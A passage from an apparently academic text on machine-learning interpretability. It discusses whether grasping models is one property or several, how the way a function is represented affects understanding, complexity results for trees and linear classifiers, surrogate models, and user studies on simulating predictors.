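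Benchmarks have the same difficulty comparing interpretability across kinds of model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but compared interpretability only within each kind of model, counting non-zero terms for linear models and nodes for trees. They also mention an earlier scoring scheme that ranked decision trees low on interpretability, which they consider counter-intuitive.

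### One property reached in two ways

A critic can accept all of this and still reject Räz's conclusion. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's criterion, the linear formula and the small tree may both be easy to grasp simply because people can use them to answer what-if questions with little effort and few mistakes. This would be a single property that the formula and the tree have for different reasons. A list of mathematical properties of functions would not include it, because it also depends on the representation and the reader.

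Räz's own starting point supports the critic, since he too explains interpretability through understanding. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* goes further and defines interpretability, transparency and explainability all in terms of understanding. On that definition, a system is interpretable if the relevant people can understand it. These include its developers, the people who deploy it and, above all, the people its decisions affect.

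So there does seem to be one general concept. But cheap answers don't give it a single scale, because the cost depends on the question:

| Question | Linear formula | Four-cell tree |
|---|---|---|
| What would 10 more square metres do to any flat's rent? | Add 120 euros | It depends on the flat |
| Which rents can the predictor give on the agency's form? | Well over a thousand different amounts | 700, 800, 1,000 or 1,200 euros |
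| If both inputs change slightly, does the rent stay the same? | Only if the two effects cancel exactly | Yes, unless the flat crosses a boundary |

The question in the top row takes less work to answer with the formula, and the other two take less work with the tree. Any single measure of effort would have to weight the kinds of question, and an agent negotiating over floor area would want different weights from an auditor who checks which rents are possible. The critic has unified the concept of grasp, but these trade-offs still prevent it from having an overall degree.

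Räz's argument still shows that there are several ways of grasping a function, and that there is no single feature a developer could maximise to make every model easier to grasp. It gives much weaker support to the idea that "interpretable" means something different for a tree and for a formula. In a later chapter, Räz describes his position as a middle course, in which he accepts more than one notion of interpretability but hopes to avoid having too many.

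Even his own cases have much in common. Grasping an additive model has two stages, first the form and then the parts. The same stages recur with MARS and with trees, although the form may be a sum or a partition.

A new kind of model does not always bring a new kind of grasp. Billa and colleagues list trees mainly as models that a person can inspect as a whole and work through, and linear and additive models mainly as ones whose parts a person can analyse separately. They put nearest-neighbour models in a further category. To predict a flat's rent, such a model finds the most similar flats in the records and typically averages their rents. Billa and colleagues argue that people could in principle understand the model's behaviour across a whole dataset by examining the stored cases. But someone who knows the prediction rule and has ten thousand records is in much the same position as the table-holder.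 Knowing the procedure is different from grasping the function, so nearest-neighbour models do not add a third kind of grasp.

### Whether the concept is worth keeping

Lipton, whose work Räz's argument is meant to strengthen, draws a harsher conclusion from the same variety. He observes that researchers often call their models interpretable without saying what they mean. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about it have a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature points to the second, since he finds that researchers want interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, fairness or the discovery of causes, and that their methods are just as varied. Even the idea that a person can work through a model in a reasonable time may have two versions, one about the size of the model and the other about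 the work needed for one prediction. These differ in deep trees, where the whole model can be very large even though a single prediction takes little work.

He proposes that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first choose a specific definition. Räz does this by restricting himself to the predictor function, so the two disagree less than their wording suggests.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, presents a more serious challenge by arguing that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a proposed technical feature captures interpretability. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Since there may be other ways to achieve these aims, treating interpretability as the problem narrows the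 search for solutions. For example, an auditor could compare the rents that a predictor gives to two groups of tenants and find a disparity without grasping the function. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan as acknowledging that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Räz answers the charge of imprecision by comparing grasp to mathematical proof. Different propositions require different methods of proof, but this does not make proof ill-defined, because the criteria for an acceptable proof are clear and it is comparatively easy to check whether a proof meets them. Similarly, people need different means to grasp different models, but we can say clearly what they have understood about each kind of model.

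The analogy with proof is a good answer to the claim that variety implies vagueness. But it works because all proofs, whatever their method, must meet the same standard, which is that the conclusion follows from the premises. If grasp is like proof in this way, it also needs a common standard, and the obvious choice is correct answers to what-if questions. The analogy therefore supports the critic's view that there is one concept, which can be satisfied in several ways. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a proof is normally either acceptable or not, while grasp comes in degrees.

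Beisbart and Räz give two replies to the argument that interpretability is only a means. The first is that interpretability may have value in itself, because understanding is among the aims of science. This reply is weak, and they concede elsewhere in the survey that scientists usually seek to understand phenomena they find worth studying, which need not include every trained model. The second reply, that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, is more convincing. The auditor who compares two groups of tenants finds only the disparity she set out to test for. If she grasped the function, she could also answer questions that nobody had thought of when she planned the test. Krishnan could still say that a direct test is better when the aim is already clear, which is consistent with the comparison with money.

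### Whether a threshold could restore a yes-or-no concept

People who write rules or contracts may need a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is interpretable. Räz considers calling a model interpretable if and only if its interpretability reaches some fixed degree. This would require each model to have a single overall degree of interpretability, and a principled choice of threshold. Everyone agrees on how to measure height, so tallness lacks only a principled threshold. Interpretability also lacks an agreed overall degree, so Räz expects a yes-or-no definition to be even harder to find than an overall degree.

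Setting a separate limit on each dimension would avoid needing an overall degree, but it would exclude the wrong models. A rule that allowed interactions only between pairs of inputs would reject the tree for the 1,500-euro flats and accept an additive model with two very jagged curves. Allowing either a small tree or a short formula would fix this case, but someone would have to extend the rule for every new form of model.

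A performance threshold is more promising. The letting agency could require that its agents, after an hour with a representation of the predictor, answer nine out of ten questions correctly within thirty seconds each. The agency could then pass or fail a formula, a tree or a set of curves without assuming that they are easy for the same reason. The result would hold only for those agents and those questions. A predictor that passed could fail if the readers were tenants, or if the questions were about the whole city instead of single flats.

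## One function in several representations: why some are easier to grasp

In such a test, the agency would also have to choose which representation of the predictor function to give the agents. The function might pass as a formula and fail as a tree, even if both give the same prediction for every flat.

In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon describes this kind of difference by separating two sorts of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if the same inferences take about the same amount of computation from each.

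Simon's example is a rectangle ABCD, with AB twice as long as BC. The line EF cuts it into two squares, and the line AC cuts it into two triangles. To show that EF and AC cross inside the rectangle, one can write a proof from the verbal description and the axioms of geometry, solve two simultaneous equations using the points' coordinates, or, as most people would prefer, draw the figure and look. The three representations carry the same information, but people generally find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest.

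Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, apply the distinction to representations on paper. For example, when the same set of points is given as a table of coordinates and as a graph, people readily recognise smooth curves, maxima and jumps in the graph but not in the table. They add that the advantage also depends on the reader's skill with the representation. A chess expert sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only single empty squares. Physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from diagrams find them largely useless.

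### Easier for which question

Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, argues that one representation is better than another only relative to a particular way of using them. In Waszek's example, a university shelves its student files by student number. Finding a file from a number is quick, but if a student forgets the number, the archivists have to go through the files one by one. If they reshelve everything by name, finding a file from a name becomes quick, but adding a new file becomes slow.

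The letting agency's table of 13,231 rents works the same way. The table-holder had to search all of it to find the nine flats that cost 820 euros. If a colleague sorts the table by rent, those flats are on neighbouring lines, but finding the rent of a given flat becomes slow. Which order is better depends on which question the clients ask.

Waszek reads Simon's theory as characterising a representation only by the operations it makes fast. A diagram and a table that make the same operations fast would then count as the same representation, while one diagram could count as two if a novice and an expert use it differently. Waszek accepts this for mental representations, which psychologists study by timing people's answers, but not for marks on paper. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani defend a computational view of mental representations, in which a representation's format depends on its computational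 profile. For predictor functions, Waszek's conclusion means that "the tree is easier to grasp than the formula" is incomplete unless we specify the readers and their questions.

### Whether the way a function is written should matter

An obvious objection is that a function is just an assignment of outputs to inputs, and the formula and the table make the same assignment for every flat on the agency's form. On this view, anyone who understands the function understands it however it is written. If the agents answer faster from the formula, that reflects their eyesight and patience, not their understanding.

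Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, answers a similar objection about scientific theories. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which Hunt takes to agree completely about the physical world and so to give the same explanations. The Lagrangian describes a system by its coordinates and velocities, and the Hamiltonian by its coordinates and momenta. If the system has a suitable symmetry, one coordinate drops out of both descriptions and the matching momentum stays constant. In the Hamiltonian, one can replace that momentum with a fixed number, which leaves fewer variables. In the Lagrangian, the matching velocity may still vary, so it remains a variable. A person can understand a spinning top through one formulation without understanding it through the other, and showing that the two are equivalent takes work.

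Hunt argues that grasping an explanation requires representing it, and representing it requires concepts. A reformulation changes a person's understanding if it changes what they need to know, or what is enough for them to know, to present the explanation. Replacing "5" with "V" everywhere changes neither, so Hunt counts it as a trivial variant.

The argument carries over to predictor functions fairly well. A person can give the rent of any flat on the form by knowing either three numbers and how to combine them, or 13,231 entries. Replacing the letter a with s in the formula would not change how much the person has to know. The objector is right that both agents have the same function in front of them, but grasp belongs to a person, and a person can access the function only through some representation.

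However, Hunt's line between trivial and significant variants doesn't quite match what people find hard. Larkin and Simon point out that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters has great difficulty reading the same words in Roman letters. Hunt would presumably call this change of alphabet trivial, yet it could make the difference between passing and failing the agency's test. Practice would remove this difficulty, but it would not shrink a tree with a thousand leaves, and some functions can't be written as a smaller tree.

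### A slanted boundary

Suppose the agency screens applicants with a predictor that outputs 1 (accept) if the applicant's savings exceed the deposit and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Both amounts come in m levels, numbered 1 to m. If x₁ is the savings and x₂ the deposit, the whole function is the inequality x₁ > x₂.

A decision tree for this function needs at least 2m − 1 leaves. The proof uses the fact that each question in an ordinary tree concerns one input, so a leaf containing the points (p, q) and (r, s) must also contain (p, s) and (r, q).

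1. Take the m points where savings equal the deposit: (1, 1), (2, 2), and so on up to (m, m). The output at each is 0. Suppose two of them, (i, i) and (j, j) with i < j, were in the same leaf. That leaf would also contain (j, i), where savings exceed the deposit and the output is 1. But a leaf has only one output. So these points need m separate leaves.
2. Take the m − 1 points where savings are one level above the deposit: (2, 1), (3, 2), and so on up to (m, m − 1). The output at each is 1. If (i + 1, i) and (j + 1, j) with i < j were in the same leaf, it would also contain (i + 1, j), where savings do not exceed the deposit and the output is 0. So these points need another m − 1 leaves.

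Together that makes 2m − 1, and a tree of exactly this size exists. Its first split tests whether savings are above level 1, and the output is "refuse" if they are not. If they are, the next split tests whether the deposit is above level 1, and the output is "accept" if it is not. If both are above level 1, the same problem remains with one level fewer.

With 100 levels, the tree has 199 leaves. A patient reader might notice the pattern in this tree, but CART would place its thresholds based on the records, and the staircase would be irregular. The function itself has only two regions, separated by a straight boundary. The tree needs so many leaves because the boundary is slanted and each split tests only one input, so the tree has to build the boundary out of steps. If a split could test whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, two leaves would be enough.

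### Odd or even

The second function has n switches as inputs and gives 1 if an odd number of them are on. One sentence describes it completely. Anyone who knows what "odd" means can tell that flipping any one switch changes the output, however the others are set, and that flipping any two leaves it unchanged.

A tree for this function needs 2ⁿ leaves. If a path reached a leaf without testing one of the switches, flipping that switch would change the correct output, but the input would still reach the same leaf, so the leaf would be wrong in one of the two cases. Every path therefore has to test all n switches, and each of the 2ⁿ settings ends in its own leaf. Ten switches need 1,024 leaves and twenty need 1,048,576.

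Algebra can do as badly as the tree or much better, depending on how we code the switches. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the function of three switches is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃,

and with n switches the sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. If we instead write −1 for on and +1 for off, the product x₁x₂…xₙ is −1 when the number of switches that are on is odd and +1 when it is even. This product is a single term, whatever n is.

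A diagram can also be short if its branches can rejoin. It only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it has one question about the first switch and two about each later one. For ten switches, it has 19 questions, compared with 1,023 in the tree.

Plotting one input at a time does not help here. If each switch is on half the time, independently of the others, the average output is ½ whether a given switch is on or off, so every single-input partial dependence plot is flat. With at least three switches, the plots for pairs are flat too. The whole function is one interaction among all n inputs, which is as complicated as interactions can get, yet it is among the easiest functions to grasp from the right sentence.

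### A product and its parts

The third function is the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Many tools present a function like this as a constant, a part for each input by itself (a main effect) and an interaction. There is more than one exact way to do it:

| Inputs measured from | Constant | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ − 1 | x₂ − 1 | (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) |

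Multiplying out the second row gives back x₁x₂. The plot for x₁ is flat in the first version and rises by 1 per unit in the second. Measuring both inputs from any other number c gives a plot with slope c, so a developer could produce any slope without changing the predictions.

The MARS example showed the same thing with a knot at 10 kilometres. Statisticians usually remove this freedom with a convention, such as requiring every part to average zero over the records. If the inputs are independent, the slope for x₁ is then the average of x₂. But the plot now depends on the records as well as the function. Two agencies using the same predictor could publish different plots of "the effect of x₁" if x₂ averaged 0 in one agency's city and 1 in the other's.

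A reader who has both the main effects and the interaction will get the right answer from either version. In the first, raising x₁ by 1 changes only the interaction, by x₂. In the second, it adds 1 through the main effect and x₂ − 1 through the interaction, for the same total of x₂. A reader who looks only at the main-effect plot gets an answer that depends on the convention. The unsplit product is easier to grasp than either version, because the reader can see at once that doubling either input doubles the output.

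Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale we use for the output. The inputs interact in the product x₁x₂, but if both are positive, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂, so the product is additive on a logarithmic scale.

### Which questions are hard for a computer

The leaf counts above measure the size of a representation. Computer scientists have also studied how much work it takes to answer questions about a model from its representation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and examines how fast the work of answering a given question grows with the size of the model. If the question belongs to an easier complexity class for one kind of model than for another, the paper calls the first kind more "c-interpretable" with respect to that question.

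A points system is a good example of a linear model of this type. Suppose that applicants for a flat answer yes or no to four items, worth 6, 6, 6 and 1 points, and that the predictor accepts anyone with at least 12. To find the smallest set of answers that guarantees acceptance for an applicant who said yes to everything, we only need to add the largest items until they reach 12, which gives two of the 6-point items. This method works for any number of items.

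Finding out whether an item ever matters is much harder. The 1-point item could tip the decision only for an applicant with exactly 11 points from the other items. Those items can only total 0, 6, 12 or 18, so the 1-point item never matters, even though its weight is not zero. With a hundred items of different values, one would have to find out whether some combination of the other items falls short of the threshold by no more than the item's value. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

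For decision trees, almost the reverse is true. A computer can check whether a feature ever matters by comparing the leaves in pairs to see whether two inputs that differ only in that feature could reach different predictions. It can calculate what share of all possible inputs the tree accepts by adding up the shares that reach each accepting leaf. But finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a given prediction is hard, because the set need not follow any path in the tree.

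The table puts together results from Barceló and colleagues and, for the last row, from *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, a 2024 paper by Bassan, Amir and Katz. "Easy" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse this prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
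| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many inputs of a given form get the output 1? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Does this input ever matter? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The networks do worst in this table, as most people would expect. Barceló and colleagues note that neither linear models nor trees do better overall. Räz reached a similar conclusion by comparing how people grasp the two kinds of model. The agreement is interesting because the theory used here does not consider human readers.

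The results concern the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier than the worst one of its size. The hard entries for linear classifiers also assume that the weights may have many digits. If all the points are small whole numbers, a computer can count the accepted applicants quickly by keeping a running tally for each possible total. The results apply to classifiers, whereas in the linear rent predictor every input with a non-zero weight affects the output, because the output is the sum itself and there is no threshold.

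Bassan and colleagues find the same contrast in additive models, where the difficulty of some questions depends on whether the model predicts a number or a category. It also depends on the inputs, because yes-or-no answers leave gaps between the possible totals, as in the points system, while continuous inputs can fill them. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines models that combine the votes of several simpler ones. A small, fixed number of trees remains tractable. For example, three trees with 20 leaves each divide the inputs into at most 8,000 joint regions, which a computer can list. But even a fixed number of linear classifiers can be intractable. Two are enough to test whether a total is exactly 11, with one checking that it is at least 11 and the other that it is at most 11.

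*A Knowledge Compilation Map* by Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compares many ways of writing yes-or-no functions by how short they can be and which questions they make easy to answer. Suppose one rulebook lists sets of conditions, and meeting every condition in any one set is enough for acceptance. Another lists requirements that an applicant must meet, each of which can be met in several ways. The first makes it easy to tell whether anyone could be accepted, but hard to tell whether everyone would be. The reverse is true of the second. Waszek's point about filing systems therefore has an exact counterpart for functions.

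"Hard" in all of these results depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, or on related assumptions about complexity classes. None of the results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An AI system at OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hard entries still stand because P versus NP remains open, but P ≠ NP alone would not imply that these questions take fully exponential time. The leaf counts for slanted boundaries and switches have direct proofs that don't depend on any of these assumptions.

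Computational difficulty is only a rough guide to human difficulty. If no procedure can answer a question quickly for large models, people can't work out the answer quickly either. But people can also struggle with a question that a procedure answers quickly, as the comparison of two 64-leaf trees showed.

### A neural network as a partition with formulas

Neural networks look quite unlike trees and linear formulas, but the most common kind is exactly a combination of the two. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit applies a hinge, like those in MARS, to a weighted sum of its inputs. A network with two hidden units might predict rents by

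f(a, d) = 500 + 8(a − 5d)₊ − 20(d − 6)₊.

For the usual flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres, the first unit gives 40 and the second gives 0, so the rent is 500 + 320 = 820 euros. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which ones are on, only a linear formula is left:

| Floor area | Distance | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|
| above 5d | up to 6 km | 500 + 8a − 40d |
| above 5d | above 6 km | 620 + 8a − 60d |
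| up to 5d | up to 6 km | 500 |
| up to 5d | above 6 km | 620 − 20d |

The table and the network contain the same information, but most readers would find the table easier to use for questions about one kind of flat, such as how much 10 more square metres would add for a large flat in the centre. One of the table's boundaries, a = 5d, is slanted, so an ordinary decision tree could only approximate it in steps.

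The trouble is the number of rows. With two inputs, each hidden unit draws a straight line across the map of flats. A new line can cross each of the earlier lines once, so the twentieth line passes through at most 20 regions and cuts each of them in two. Starting from one region, 20 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211. In general, k hidden units in a single layer divide n inputs into at most

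C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of k. For 20 units and 10 inputs, this comes to 616,666.

Such a network has only 241 parameters: 200 weights from inputs to units, one constant for each unit, 20 weights from the units to the output, and a final constant. A table of its regions could have 616,666 rows, each with a formula of 11 numbers, for a total of nearly 6.8 million numbers. It is easy to compute one output from the parameters, but hard to see from them how the function behaves. The table shows the behaviour in every region but is too long for anyone to read.

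The figure is a maximum, so a trained network may have far fewer regions, and many of them may contain no realistic input. If the developers have 10,000 records, these can lie in at most 10,000 regions, but 10,000 linear formulas are still far more than anyone could take in.

The exact form can still give a reader a correct account of the function near a given flat. A computer can easily find which units are on for that flat and print the formula for its region, along with the conditions under which the formula holds. Räz expects that to grasp the function as a whole, people will have to combine an understanding of formal properties with visualisation, as they do for MARS and additive models. He warns that the methods for those models will not transfer straightforwardly to deep networks, because people would need to grasp complex interactions among a great many inputs.

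### Stand-in models

If no readable representation of f is available, one can look for a readable function close to f. A stand-in model, or surrogate, is a simpler model M trained to imitate f, so that M(x) ≈ f(x). According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of an opaque model and prefer to explain its predictions afterwards.

Local stand-ins imitate f near one input. LIME, the best-known method, creates variations of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to closer variations. How much we can learn about f from the formula depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, at 4 kilometres, the rent predicted by the four-cell predictor jumps from 700 to 1,000 euros above 80 square metres. If we fit a straight line around the flat of 60 square metres, weighting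 all areas equally for simplicity, the line is level when the neighbourhood extends 20 square metres either way, but rises by about 4 euros per square metre when it extends 30. The second line shows that larger flats can cost more, but the predictor doesn't add 4 euros per square metre anywhere.

Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes further problems with local methods. Repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation for the same prediction. Adding a constant to all the input data did not affect a model's performance, but it caused several methods to attribute the model's predictions to the wrong inputs. In one system for diagnosing pneumonia, heatmaps marked the regions of an X-ray that mattered most, but even the hottest regions contained both useful and useless information, so a clinician had to guess what the model had detected there.

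Páez therefore recommends global stand-ins, at least in combination with local ones. These are small trees, lists of rules or short checklists that imitate f for all inputs, such as a decision tree that imitates a model of diabetes risk. Páez compares them to toy models in science, such as Boyle's law and Schelling's checkerboard, from which people learn something about gases and cities even though the models are far too simple to be accurate. Páez acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a toy model in science usually represents the same part of the world as the full-scale model, whereas a stand-in represents another model. Whether a stand-in represents f well enough depends on its users and their purposes. They understand f through the stand-in to the degree that they can use it to draw inferences about f.

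*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Schmid, 2026) proposes a different type of global stand-in, made of simpler subfunctions that people can look at separately. As with the product x₁x₂, the reader would also need to know which convention the method uses to divide the function into parts.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, offers a more general defence. Human experts often make good decisions but explain them badly. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report, yet people still rely on them because their judgement has proved reliable. Oh thinks explanations of models deserve the same treatment and need only "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the user has stated and tested. Oh excludes methods that do no better than chance.

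This defence is about using models to learn about nature, where an approximation can suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test by experiment. The experiment can confirm the hypothesis even if the approximation misdescribed the model. Someone who wants to grasp f can't rely on such an experiment, because a misdescription of f is itself the error they want to avoid. The demand for stated and tested limits still applies to them.

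### Whether one grasps the wrong function

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of stand-ins. In a 2019 paper, she argues that developers should stop using them to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions, and that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. A stand-in that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of inputs is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user often can't tell which inputs those are. A person who studies the stand-in M may come to grasp it perfectly, but M is a different function from the original model f.

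The objection doesn't touch every kind of simplification. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as something one does to an explanation in order to produce another that is easier to understand. They hold that making a model more complex never makes it less explainable, only harder to understand, and they separate isomorphic interpretations from approximative ones. An exact rewriting, which belongs with the isomorphic kind, leaves the person with the same function. For example, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that every decision tree has an equivalent decision list. The list for the four-cell predictor can be quite short:

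1. If the flat is more than 3 km out and larger than 80 m², the rent is 1,000 euros.
2. Otherwise, if it is more than 3 km out, the rent is 700 euros.
3. Otherwise, if it is larger than 50 m², the rent is 1,200 euros.
4. Otherwise, the rent is 800 euros.

The reader has to remember that each rule applies only when the earlier ones do not, but every rent is correct. The table of a network's regions is also exact, but it has 616,666 rows, so it doesn't make the network easier to understand, which was its purpose. A large network often has no exact form that people can read, only approximate ones.

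How much the approximation limits the agent's grasp of f depends on what the developers know about the error. Suppose they know that M never differs from f by more than 30 euros. If M adds 120 euros for 10 extra square metres, then f adds between 60 and 180, since M could be off by 30 at each end. The agent can't give the exact amount but can be certain that the predicted rent rises. If M adds only 40 euros, the change in f could be anywhere from a decrease of 20 to an increase of 100, so the agent should not say whether the rent rises or falls. Within these limits, the agent does grasp f itself, though only coarsely.

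An average is much less useful. If M is within 30 euros of f for 95 per cent of the flats in the records, the remaining 5 per cent might be scattered at random, or they might be all the flats with a roof terrace, in which case an agent who relies on M will be wrong about every such flat. A limit that holds for all inputs is hard to establish, for the same reasons that it is hard to infer a whole function from a limited number of probes. Páez observes that many global methods don't even show how the stand-in's performance changes as it gets simpler.

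Rudin prefers to train a readable model in the first place, and Räz cites Rudin's view that in many cases this loses no accuracy. This proposal creates a problem for defenders of stand-ins. If M predicts rents as well as f does, the agency could use M and discard f, and its agents would then grasp the function that sets the rents. If f predicts better, its advantage comes from flats where the two functions differ, and anyone who uses M to anticipate f will mispredict f's output for those flats.

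The argument is convincing for an agency that can choose its own model, but less so for people who can't. A tenant rejected by another company's system cannot replace it with a simpler one, and may have to choose between a rough stand-in and nothing. The stand-in can still suggest which changes to try, and if the company lets the tenant resubmit the form, a single resubmission will show whether f gives the result the stand-in predicts.

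## Testing whether people can predict what a model will do

A tenant who resubmits the form checks a prediction about the model against its actual output. Experimenters test people the same way. They show someone a representation of a predictor function, ask what the model will do with a certain input, and compare the answer with the model's output.

### Four ways to measure grasp

In forward simulation, a person receives an input and predicts the model's output. In a what-if test, also called counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input and the model's output for it, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed in a specified way. Experimenters can also ask people to state the rule the model follows or to rate their own understanding.

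| Measure | Example for the linear rent predictor | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What is the rent of 70 m² at 4 km? | Kuorikoski and Ylikoski |
| What-if test | The usual flat costs 820 euros. What if it had 10 m² more? | Kuorikoski and Ylikoski |
| Stating the rule | How does the predictor set rents? | Hills |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand it, from 1 to 5? | None |

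Testing De Regt and Dieks's criterion would require asking people questions about directions and shapes that they have to answer without calculating, such as whether a flat further out ever costs more. Wilkenfeld's mental representations are harder to test separately, because an experimenter sees only people's answers.

Of the four letting agents, the table-holder and the calculator user would pass a forward simulation test if they could keep their tools. The reciter could state the rule word for word but not apply it to a flat. The confident agent would rate herself highly.

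### Trees, linear classifiers and small networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of different kinds of model, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression calculates a weighted sum, as the linear rent predictor does, and converts it into a probability.

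The models had been trained on synthetic data with two to five inputs, named only by letters, so participants could not answer from knowledge of the subject. For each model, participants first worked out whether the output for a given set of inputs was yes or no, then said what it would be after one input changed. Half the correct answers were yes and half the changes reversed the output, so participants would be right 50 per cent of the time if they guessed or if they assumed that the change made no difference.

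Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said that they had fully tried:

| Model | Simulation correct | What-if correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better on both tasks with trees than with logistic regression or neural networks. Their what-if answers for neural networks were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the simulation task alone, the difference between logistic regression and neural networks could have been due to chance.

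Guessing alone would score about 50 per cent, so these percentages overstate how many people could work out the answer. If we roughly assume that each person either knew the answer or guessed, the percentage who knew is twice the score minus 100. That is 54 per cent for simulating the trees, 27 per cent for logistic regression and 20 per cent for the networks. Logistic regression has a reputation for being interpretable, but by this estimate only about a quarter of the participants could reliably work through one with at most five inputs.

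The comparison has a serious confound because each kind of model had its own layout. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and could follow it from question to question. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product and another for the total. The network was a series of these worksheets, one page per layer. People may have found the trees easier because of the function itself, because of the diagram, or because following a path requires no multiplication.

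The logistic regression worksheet also required more calculation than the question needed. Its last step was to compute 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who noticed this could skip the calculation. A worksheet that ended with "answer yes if the total is zero or more" would represent the same yes-or-no function, and people would probably have made fewer mistakes with it.

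Participants also had to work out the what-if question differently for different models. For logistic regression and the networks, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. In the example worksheet, input a has a weight of 0.2, so a person who understands the formula knows that raising a by 10 adds 2 to the old total. With a tree, participants could follow the diagram again from the top. For all three models, people spent much less time on the what-if question than on the simulation, which Slack and colleagues take as a sign that participants were not recalculating everything.

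### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to every kind of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on an input. At each question in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. In their example, one input takes 17 operations to reach its leaf after five questions, and another takes 32 after ten. Both counts equal 3D + 2, where D is the number of questions, so the four-cell rent tree, which asks two questions about any flat, would take 8 operations.

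People took longer to simulate models that used more operations, and sometimes needed more than 30 minutes for a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. The operation counts for logistic regression and neural networks didn't overlap, so the data can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the kind of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the experiment were neural networks.

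The operation count measures the work needed for one prediction, which can be small even if the function as a whole is hard to grasp. The exact tree for the linear rent predictor has 13,231 leaves but takes at most 47 operations for any flat. Someone could follow such a path without mistakes and never learn that rents rise with floor area. Slack and colleagues treat their tasks as a minimum requirement. If people cannot do them, the model is not even locally interpretable, but success doesn't show that people grasp the whole function.

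### The same predictions with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided much of the layout problem by using a single kind of model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people worked with linear formulas that predicted the selling prices of apartments in New York.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a formula that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight inputs. Half of each group could see the coefficients. Another group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two formulas gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments shown. After ten practice apartments with the model's predictions, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The experiment measured how far each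 guess was from the model's prediction.

People who could see the two-input formula made much smaller errors than the others, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. A later analysis of both experiments found that people who could see the eight-input formula predicted the model worst, even compared with people who had seen no coefficients and had only the practice apartments to go by. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed them.

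This is good evidence that an exact representation can fail to help, since the visible formula contained everything needed to calculate each price. It also supports Lipton's doubts about linear models with many inputs, even though eight is not very many. However, the finding about the eight-input formula is less secure than the one about the two-input formula, because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

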